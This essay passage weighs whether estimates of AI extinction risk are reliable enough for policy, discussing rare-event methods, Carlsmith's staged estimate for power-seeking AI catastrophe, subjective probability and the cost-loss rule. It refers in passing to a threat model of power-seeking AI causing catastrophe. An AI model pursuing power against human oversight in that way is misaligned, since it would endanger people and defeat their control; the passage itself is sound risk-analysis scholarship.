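The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* that governments shouldn't rely on estimates of the probability of extinction by AI. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics and counts of asteroids. They say that extinction by AI has neither a suitable set of past cases nor a tested theory, so its probability can only be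 estimated by personal judgement. They add that a forecaster's good record on ordinary questions doesn't show skill at predicting very unlikely events.

The methods for estimating rare events support much of this objection. Extreme value theory extrapolates from smaller events to larger ones of the same kind, and people disagree about whether today's AI accidents are smaller versions of the catastrophe. Splitting needs a model that can produce the catastrophe. Checking an estimate would also take many observations. If 3% were correct, a forecaster would have to observe about 80 independent worlds to expect evidence favoring it over 0.38% by 20 to 1.

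Some estimates divide the path into stages, as splitting does. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2022) multiplied six conditional probabilities, ranging from 40% to 95%, and got about 5% for a catastrophe by 2070. Readers can see which stages they disagree about, and new evidence can change the estimate for a single stage. But each probability is a judgement, whereas in splitting it comes from counting the results of many runs. Lowering all six probabilities by a third brings the result below 0.5%.

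*In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Scott Alexander, 2024) argues that a probability can express a degree of belief about a one-off event, and does so more clearly than a word like "unlikely". On this view, a forecaster who gives a probability of 3% isn't claiming to summarize past cases. The argument explains what such a number means without showing that it is reliable.

A stronger reply is that governments must either act or not act, and in choosing they implicitly judge whether the risk is large enough to matter. Under the cost-loss rule, a precaution that would remove the risk is worthwhile if the probability of the event exceeds the precaution's cost divided by the loss. If the precaution costs a ten-thousandth of the loss, both 3% and 0.38% are high enough, so the government needn't decide between them. If it costs 1% of the loss, the precaution is worthwhile at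 3% but not at 0.38%, and nobody has the data to determine which estimate is right. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies that would help across a wide range of estimates. The dispute therefore matters most for expensive or restrictive measures, because their justification depends on which estimate is used.
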